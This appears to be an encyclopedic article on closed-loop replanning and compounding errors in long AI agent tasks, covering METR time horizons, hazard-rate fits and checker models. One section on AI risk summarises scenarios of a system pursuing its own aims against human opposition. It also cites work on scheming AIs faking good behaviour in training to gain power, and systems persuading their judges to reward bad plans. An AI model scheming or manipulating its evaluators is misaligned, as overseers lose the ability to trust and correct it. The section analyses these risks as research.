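# Closed-Loop Replanning as a Remedy for Compounding Errors in Long Tasks

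## Open-loop and closed-loop action, and the argument for replanning

In closed-loop replanning, an agent carrying out a long task checks the results of its actions as it goes and revises the rest of its plan when those results differ from what it expected. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. The term "closed-loop" comes from control engineering, where the loop is the path that carries a measurement of the result back to whatever chooses the next action. Closed-loop replanning now figures in a dispute over whether AI systems that learn from tasks with quick, clear results could also carry out strategies that take months or years.

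### Definitions

In open-loop execution, an agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions without using anything it could observe along the way. In closed-loop execution, it chooses each action, or each short run of actions, based on the latest observations. Replanning is a more thorough form of closed-loop execution in which the agent revises the remaining plan after an observation, rather than adjusting only the next action.

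Suppose a ship leaves for a port 1,000 km away with a faulty compass that puts every heading 2 degrees off to the same side. If the crew sets a course once and never checks the ship's position, the ship misses the port by 1,000 × tan 2°, or about 35 km. Now suppose the crew checks the position by satellite every 100 km and sets a new course for the port. With the same faulty compass, each leg still strays by 100 × tan 2°, or about 3.5 km. But each new course starts from the ship's actual position and corrects for earlier drift, so the ship misses the port by roughly the error of the last leg, 3.5 km. Checking every 10 km would reduce the miss to about 350 metres, even though the crew steers no more accurately on any leg.

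Re-aiming in this way doesn't change the plan, which is to sail straight to that port. If the crew learns at the sixth fix that ice has closed the harbour, and works out a route to another port with a stop for fuel, it is replanning. The boundary is not sharp, since every new heading also revises the route very slightly.

The same distinction applies to language-model agents, which are programs built around a model that produces text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, separates the agent itself, meaning the model and how it picks its next action, from the "harness", the surrounding software that runs the actions, stores information and retries after failures. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which such agents work, expresses the open-loop case in symbols. The agent receives one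 initial observation $o_0$ and chooses its action at step $t$ by the rule $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$, so nothing that happens after the start can change what it does. In the closed-loop case, the rule also uses the later observations, $\pi(a_t \mid o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$. One of the survey's open-loop examples is HuggingGPT, which plans a complete sequence of subtasks from the user's first request and does not revise it based on their results.

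Open-loop execution is often sensible because it is simpler, needs less computation, and performs nearly as well as closed-loop execution in predictable settings. Chen and colleagues find that planning everything first works well as long as the initial plan still holds many steps later, and that researchers have moved towards alternating planning with action as they have taken on less predictable tasks. A middle course is for the agent to write a full plan, follow it, and replan only when something goes wrong.

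### The dispute

Sceptics about AI strategists point to how current systems acquire their skills. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. This works best when the scores are quick and reliable, as they are when code passes or fails its tests. A company sees the result of a ten-year strategy only once, after ten years, and that result also depends on luck and on what competitors did. The sceptics infer that skill at tasks like coding will not carry over to tasks like strategy.

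Sceptics give two reasons to expect AI to struggle with long strategic tasks. First, errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failure, the whole chain succeeds only about 37% of the time. Second, the outcomes of strategic work arrive late, which leaves little feedback for learning or correcting course. Some sceptics add that large social systems are chaotic, so even a very clever forecaster can't make useful forecasts beyond a certain point. On this view, AI would make an excellent engineer but a mediocre chief executive.

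Measurements of the length of task that AI systems can finish have given both sides something to argue from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half of the time. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and then ran AI models on the same ones. OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models of that year, came out at around 110 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. (Chen and colleagues use the bare word "horizon" for something else, the number of decisions or actions that a task requires. That is a property of the task, while a time horizon belongs to the system attempting it.)

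The steady lengthening of time horizons seems to count against the view that long tasks will defeat these systems, but that depends on the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, is an update on abilities that bear on AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while judgment lagged behind coding. When the researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

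These results give some support to part of the sceptics' case. Scoring an argument can be a short task, so a model that does it badly lacks the kind of skill that automatic checking helps to train, rather than failing through accumulated errors. According to Newsroom America, the open question is how far progress on tasks with automatic checks carries over to work that has no clear standard of success or takes a long time to judge, such as deciding what to research next. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, takes a similar view of business strategy, predicting that AI will enter the field where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

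### The reply, premise by premise

Advocates of replanning reply that the sceptics leave out feedback during the task. Firms and governments commonly carry out a ten-year strategy in steps, see how each one turns out, and change the plan accordingly. An AI system could do the same, and would then need to be good at taking each step and interpreting its result.

Set out as premises, the reply runs:

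1. Long tasks fail mainly through uncorrected error: small mistakes that persist, or that cause further mistakes.
2. Long tasks divide into steps with observable results.
3. Those results are true guides to the final goal, so that an agent that keeps them on track also keeps the goal on track.
4. The results arrive while something can still be done about them.
5. The agent notices when a result deviates from what the plan requires, and can repair the deviation.

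Conclusion: long-horizon competence is largely short-horizon competence repeated.

An intermediate signal is an observation that arrives before the end of a task and bears on whether the task is going well. Premises 2 to 4 are claims about such signals, and so about the world in which the agent acts. Premise 5 covers whether an agent can use them.

The ship example was built so that all five premises hold, but it is easy to change it so that one of them fails. If the owners picked the wrong port, accurate steering still delivers the cargo to the wrong place, and uncorrected error is not the cause. In fog, with a dead receiver, the crew has no position at all. If the receiver works but the chart is wrong, each fix helps the crew steer toward the place where the chart shows the harbour, not toward the harbour itself. A reef 60 km out will sink a ship whose first fix comes at 100 km. Even a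 perfect fix does not help if the crew is asleep or the rudder has jammed.

If the premises hold, replanning directly addresses the problem of accumulating errors. The 37% figure applies to an agent that leaves every failure uncorrected. If an agent catches and repairs failures, its chance of finishing depends instead on how many it catches and how much work each repair takes.

The argument from chaos is also weaker when an agent can replan. An agent that acts without observing has to forecast the whole course of events before it starts, while one that will observe again next week needs a good forecast only for that week and a rough idea of which direction is promising after that. If long-range forecasts are poor for everyone, agents have a reason to commit to less in advance, and they can do so without being unusually good at forecasting.

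The reply to the worry about training is less direct. A system may never have trained on anything lasting ten years, but according to this reply it does not need to, because on any given day it faces a task that takes about a day and ends in a result, which is much closer to what it did train on.

The word "largely" in the conclusion allows for abilities that belong to the task as a whole. Somebody has to choose the goal and divide the work into steps, and the agent has to keep the goal in mind while it works on each step. Chen and colleagues call this last ability "coherence", meaning that the agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it. They describe models that solve hard problems in one go but, on tasks lasting hours, lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. Defenders of the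 reply can count these lapses as ordinary errors that a good enough check would catch, but a sceptic can answer that a check will not catch much if the agent making it has forgotten the goal.

### Why the argument matters for AI risk

In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, a system pursues its own aim over a long period against human opposition. If skill learned on short tasks doesn't transfer to long ones, developers could build very capable coders and researchers without also building capable long-range strategists, and people assisted by these tools might keep the advantage in anything that takes years. But if the premises of the argument for replanning hold, training on short tasks would set no firm limit on the length of the projects a system can complete.

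It concerns competence, however, which is separate from aims. A system might be able to carry out a ten-year project while having no goals of its own beyond the current afternoon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes such a case in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. A person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI system proposes a plan and then a series of next steps that respond to events. It cares only about the reward the person gives for each immediate proposal. If the person can recognise good proposals but not come up with them, the system's best way of earning reward may be to propose steps that actually lead to the money.

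This is closed-loop replanning with a human judging each step. Carlsmith suggests that such a system may be best understood as a succession of agents, each with a very short view. Developers could use it to get long-range results without training systems on long-term goals, and Carlsmith thinks such training would make scheming more likely. But Carlsmith also worries that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system of this kind into a dangerous long-term one. The results also depend on the judge, because a system that can persuade the judge to reward bad plans will produce plans that look good but do not work.

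### Correcting during a task and learning between tasks

The word "feedback" covers both correcting an error and learning from it, and the dispute tends to confuse the two. The crew that checks its ship's position every 100 km corrects course nine times without learning anything, so the ship drifts as much on the tenth leg as on the first and will drift the same way on the next voyage. If the crew compares the logs in port, finds that the compass is 2 degrees off and has it adjusted, it has learned, and every later voyage will be straighter. A crew could also do this mid-voyage, after noticing three drifts in a row to the same side, so correction and learning can overlap, but either can happen without the other.

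For language-model agents, adapting during a task differs greatly from learning across tasks. Chen and colleagues' survey distinguishes systems that carry information through a single episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, from systems that carry it across episodes. An agent may discover halfway through a task that a website rejects a certain date format, and adapt. But it will start the next task without that knowledge unless the discovery is stored in an external memory or in the model's parameters. The survey describes one system, WebCoach, that was designed to pass guidance between sessions for this reason. Stored lessons can, however, become outdated or interfere with one another.

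Learning between tasks also suffers most obviously from slow outcomes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Narayanan argues that AI products can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. That takes time, because developers have to wait for the data and, as Cotra puts the argument, people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system works out its bugs. A travel-booking agent can replace a sold-out flight within seconds, but its makers may need a year of bookings to find out which of its habits annoy business travellers.

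The argument for replanning is about correction during a task, so it is fully compatible with Narayanan's point. A firm that finds out only once a decade whether a ten-year strategy worked will learn very slowly how to write better ones, but it may still steer its current strategy well if it gets sales figures every month. Premise 5 does depend on learning, though, because an agent must already have learned to tell a bad month from a failing strategy and to know what to do about each.

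## When errors compound over a long task and when they do not

The 37% figure for a chain of 100 steps comes from a formula that the computer scientist Yann LeCun used in a 2023 debate about language models. These models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each choice on the text so far. LeCun supposed that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens then stays correct with probability

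$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. LeCun titled the slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same algebra applies to an agent's actions, with steps in place of tokens, and sceptics about long tasks use it in that form.

### Two assumptions behind the formula

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over its two assumptions. It assumes that errors are independent, meaning the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened at the others. It also assumes that errors are unrecoverable, so a single one ruins the whole attempt.

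Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often an agent finishes a long task without a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average. If every step has the same independent chance of error, the agent will finish about 37% of its 100-step tasks without a mistake. If all the errors instead come from the one run in ten in which it has misread the instructions, and it gets 10% of steps wrong in those runs, it will finish about 90% without a mistake.

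The assumption that errors are unrecoverable fails whenever a model writing out its reasoning notices a wrong intermediate answer and replaces it. The chance of a correct final answer then falls and rises again, which the formula does not allow. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes systems that work with a checker. Miranda's alternative model has two states, on track and off track, with some chance at each step of getting back on track. If an agent goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 20%, it has about a 95% chance of being on track at both step 100 and step 10,000. Miranda proposes to test whether the formula or the two-state model better fits the success of real systems that use a strict checker, such as the one for the proof language Lean, to accept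 or reject each step.

LeCun's side can still point out that some errors are final, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. A model that has made an error may also be in a situation that its training hardly covered, which would make it worse at recovering.

### How step accuracy sets the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keep both assumptions for the sake of argument and turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate $s$. Write $p = 1-e$ for the accuracy of a single step. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so the length is

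$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When the error rate $e$ is small, $\ln p$ is very close to $-e$, so the length at 50% success is about $0.69/e$, and halving the error rate doubles that length. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy raises it from 34 steps to 69. The next doubling, to 138 steps, takes only half a percentage point more. Single-step tests would show progress levelling off while the length of task the model could finish kept doubling, which is the illusion Sinha and colleagues' title refers to.

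So compounding does not by itself support the sceptics' view. An agent that is 99% accurate does badly on long tasks, but small improvements in accuracy let it complete much longer ones, and an agent could reach very long tasks without ever correcting a mistake. However, as the last column shows, work that has to succeed 99% of the time needs a far lower error rate at any given length.

No single success rate can refute the formula, because some value of $e$ will always reproduce it. For example, an agent that gets half of its 10,000-token programs right fits the formula with an error rate of about one token in 14,400. Testing the formula requires measuring how success changes with length.

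### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

METR's time-horizon data are the main place to look. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation keeps its current measurements, describes the method. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the human experts' successful times, and an AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve,

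$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person. Nor can an agent reach a long horizon through sheer quantity, because METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

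The logistic curve is convenient, but it isn't derived from a theory of how agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve based on one. It uses the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Here, the hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, with minutes measured in human working time. If this rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

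This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it predicts that the 80% time horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, of the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. The 99% time horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% one, or less than a minute for that model. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two, and took this as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, well above the rate a constant hazard would imply.

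In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with length. In terms of the 50% time horizon $T_{50}$, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

A shape parameter $k$ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be below 1 for every AI model. The estimates were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for agents with the same 50% time horizon.

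| Shape parameter $k$ | Task one-tenth of $T_{50}$ | Task twice $T_{50}$ | Task ten times $T_{50}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been persuasive, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one. Ord also pointed out that $k$ had hardly changed as models improved. Newer agents had a lower hazard at every length, but the gap between their curve and the human one had not closed.

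The Weibull curve fits better than a constant hazard, but no better than METR's logistic curve, and perhaps slightly worse. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but differ widely at the edges, where the Weibull puts the 99% time horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as the more plausible account but calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Results on mathematics problems have not settled the choice either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI models on a public collection of such problems, compared exponential with logistic decay and found that both gave closely matching model rankings and similar horizons.

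### Why a falling hazard does not prove error correction

We would expect a falling hazard if agents repaired their mistakes. But these METR data record whether an attempt passed, not when it went wrong. The hazard "as the task goes on" therefore comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones.

Ord noted the problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper. In a simple example, half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Within each group the hazard is constant and the agent never corrects anything. Averaged over both groups, the agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 58% success rate at one hour would imply 34% at two hours and 11% at four. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come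 from the easy group, so the pooled results show a falling hazard.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, a GPT-5 agent solved about a third every time, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Repeated attempts by one system at one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, while a model that assumed independent attempts predicted about 60%. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of what looks like luck accumulating over a long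 task.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with the time it took people. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A constant hazard per minute can't produce that flat stretch. It would give an agent with a 90% chance of success on two-minute tasks about a 21% chance on 30-minute ones, which are 15 times as long.

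These findings weaken Ord's original inference that agents recover poorly, because it relied on a constant hazard and the hazard isn't constant. They also weaken the opposite inference. A falling hazard suggests that agents recover, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce one. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to make every step equally difficult and observe the agent throughout the task.

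### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with a task simple enough that small models can do any single step. They gave a model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they gave it a word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed and the words supplied the plan, so any errors had to come from execution.

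The study measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updated its previous total at that turn, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically count against every later turn.

The first models they tested were open ones from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the failure rate would not have reached half until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the arithmetic was no harder for the small ones. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, so the independence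 assumption failed in a way that makes long tasks harder.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length alone had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

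Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Asking models to verify their own answers didn't fully remove this effect, and neither did prompting them to reason step by step.

Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, behaved differently. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the training rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped non-thinking models, which gives some support to the second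 reason.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a flawless run. It matters for replanning because an agent trying to recover from a mistake needs a record of what it has done, and for some models that record leads to further errors. Clearing the record helps in a running sum but could hurt in a project where the agent must remember which approaches have failed. The experiment shows how execution degrades without outside correction, but it doesn't measure how well an agent would use such correction, because the models received no feedback about whether their totals were right.

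In a separate test, the researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six. Among 2025's thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula for $H_s(p)$, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. All of these models are now several generations old, and their scores are most useful as a measure of how much reasoning before answering can help. Addition is also easier than many long tasks, because a model can split the sum into parts and add them in any order. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic settings, including WebShop, in which an agent shops on a simulated website.

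### METR's trend and its critics

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

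Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November to cover this range. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on their update, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, because few people have been timed on week-long tasks.

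METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much more sensitive. They rose by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were counted, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of four months, a shift of that size equals nearly five months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

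METR's own corrections support the same conclusion. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. METR (2026) had also acknowledged in January that the 80% horizons have another weakness. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can tilt and lower its 80% horizon, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

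Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps on METR's chart mean equal progress, though they do not dispute the exponential growth. Tasks between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects older models. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising as tasks take people longer, as it has so far. If difficulty levelled off among tasks of several weeks, the trend would speed up, and if it rose steeply, the trend would slow down, even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, reaches a similar conclusion by showing that four reasonable statistical models fit METR's data equally well but give very different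 forecasts.

The sharpest criticism concerns what METR's tasks leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own staff's work. Faisal reports that Naam's figures give time horizons, at 80% success, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam estimates that extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert the models' scores on a broader capability index into time horizons. But METR also expects a gap, because its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically, while most jobs are messier. An agent working on such a task can often run the code to see whether it works. If this partly explains the long horizons, they will be shorter where results are harder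 to check.

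## How checking and correcting changes the odds of finishing

An agent that can run its code and see that it fails can discard the attempt and try again. Adding this to LeCun's formula requires only two more numbers.

### Checking each step and redoing failures

Suppose each step comes out right with probability $p$. A check then catches a faulty step with probability $d$, the detection rate, and wrongly rejects a good step with probability $f$. The agent redoes a rejected step until the check accepts it. On any attempt, the chance of a right and accepted step is $p(1-f)$, and the chance of a faulty and accepted one is $(1-p)(1-d)$. Otherwise the agent tries again with the same odds. The chance that the step it finally keeps is right is therefore

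$$q = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

The table applies this to an agent with 99% accuracy per step and a check that rejects 5% of good work.

| Detection rate | Accuracy of accepted steps | Steps at 50% success | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 99.47% | 131 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.89% | 652 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99.989% | 6,519 | 90% |

These gains require few extra attempts, since the agent makes only about 1,060 to get 1,000 accepted steps. False alarms mostly add time, although each retry is also another chance for a fault to go undetected. If the check rejected half of all correct attempts, the agent would need about 2,000 attempts, and at a detection rate of 0.9 its chance of success would drop from 35% to 13%.

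The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-f}{1-d}.$$

The check multiplies the odds that a step is right by the last fraction, which is 9.5 for $d=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. The agent can then go about 9.5 times as far before its chance of success falls to half. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of reliable problem-solving, measures the value of a checker by this fraction. It compares the result with John von Neumann's work on computers, which showed that redundancy and error correction can make a computer as reliable as desired, even from unreliable parts, if the parts are good enough. A check is good enough if its fraction is above 1, because a check with a fraction of exactly 1 rejects good and bad work equally often and leaves the odds unchanged.

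Success still falls exponentially with length, but the rate of decline now depends on the faults that the check misses. Raising the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.99 helps as much as making the agent ten times as accurate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from agent runs in three domains, where finding and correcting the first error matters more for reliability than making fewer errors. Locating the error reduces the amount of work that the agent must redo. If a perfect check came only at the end of 1,000 steps and did not locate the error, the agent would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to get one without errors. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 1,010 steps on average, including retries.

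Measured checks are much weaker than the check in the best row of the table. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final check on 229 completed retail tasks rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. Correct results made up 40% of all runs and 58% of accepted ones. On a smaller set of 58 airline tasks, the check rejected 61% of wrong results and 41% of correct ones. These rates apply to whole tasks, but if a check on single steps had the retail rates, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete 1,000 steps only about 0.8% of the time.

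Repairing a rejected step is riskier than starting it again. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models an agent that tries to repair whatever the check flags. Its repairs fix a share $r$ of real faults and break a share $b$ of the good steps flagged by mistake, so accuracy per step becomes

$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)dr.$$

If each step has a $p=0.99$ chance of being good and the check wrongly flags a good step with probability $f=0.05$, it flags about five good steps for every faulty one. Even if the agent catches and fixes every fault, checking does more harm than good if the repairs break more than a fifth of the good steps that were flagged.

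Dastidar, whose company sells the system under test, measured these rates on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The check flagged eight results, all of them faulty, and the system repaired six. The check missed another 32 faulty results, so its detection rate was only 0.20. Because it raised no false alarms, it could not damage correct results, but the repairs removed just 15% of the errors. At those rates, an agent that is 99% accurate on each step would have a 50% chance of finishing an 81-step task, compared with a 69-step task without the check.

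### Faults that retries and extra checks do not remove

The check-and-redo formula gives every retry the same chance of success. But an average accuracy of 99% could also mean that the agent fails the same 1% of steps every time. When it reaches one of those steps, it will keep producing faulty versions until the check misses one, or forever if the check is perfect. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result, which suggests that real tasks are partly like this.

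In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry short programming problems until a program passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Retrying raised the chance of finding a program that passed, but not the chance that a passing program was correct. Weaker models more often produced false passes, meaning programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by a strong one. Problems that needed many attempts also tended to be hard, which made a false pass more likely. When the researchers assigned a penalty to false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

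A checker can also repeat its mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined sets of eight answers by a small model to the same maths problem. The checker's errors were so closely related that eight answers gave as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent answers would. If a checker rejects a correct answer because it can't parse a fraction, it may well reject the next correct answer too.

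Adding more checks helps to the extent that they miss different faults. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each wrong answer as having its own probability of passing a check. Early checks remove the wrong answers that are easy to spot, and the ones that remain are more likely to pass later checks too. In one example, half of the original answers are right, each check misses 30% of wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of answers that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, and ten checks raise it only to 98.2%.

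Some faults may escape every available check, which limits how far checking can reduce the error rate. If such faults make up 10% of the agent's total, the checks together can detect at most 90% of faults, and an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete 1,000 steps at most about 36% of the time. Taking a majority vote among several attempts at each step has the same weakness.

There is good evidence that a model tends to miss its own errors when it checks them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. In Dastidar's spreadsheet test, the system rescued two results instead of six when the model that had made the spreadsheet also checked it, though this comes from single runs. Better agents don't necessarily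 solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors, because weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. An agent's accuracy could therefore rise while the detection rate fell. Han advises making the checker more different from the agent, by using another family of models or an outside source of evidence, rather than adding more checks of the same kind.

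### Correcting a gradual drift

Many tasks go wrong by degrees. A ship strays from its course or a project runs over budget, and the question at each step is how far off it is. A simple model of this is

$$e_{t+1} = (a-k)\,e_t + w_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the deviation at step $t$ and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent from step to step. The number $a$ is the natural growth of the deviation, and $k$ is the strength of the agent's correction.

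If $a=1$ and $k=0$, past deviations persist uncorrected and accumulate as a random walk. The variance grows by $\sigma^2$ at every step, so the typical deviation after $t$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, or $10\sigma$ after 100 steps. If $a$ is above 1, still without correction, deviations grow exponentially. At $a=1.1$, a deviation of 1 km grows to 117 km in 50 steps and to nearly 14,000 km in 100.

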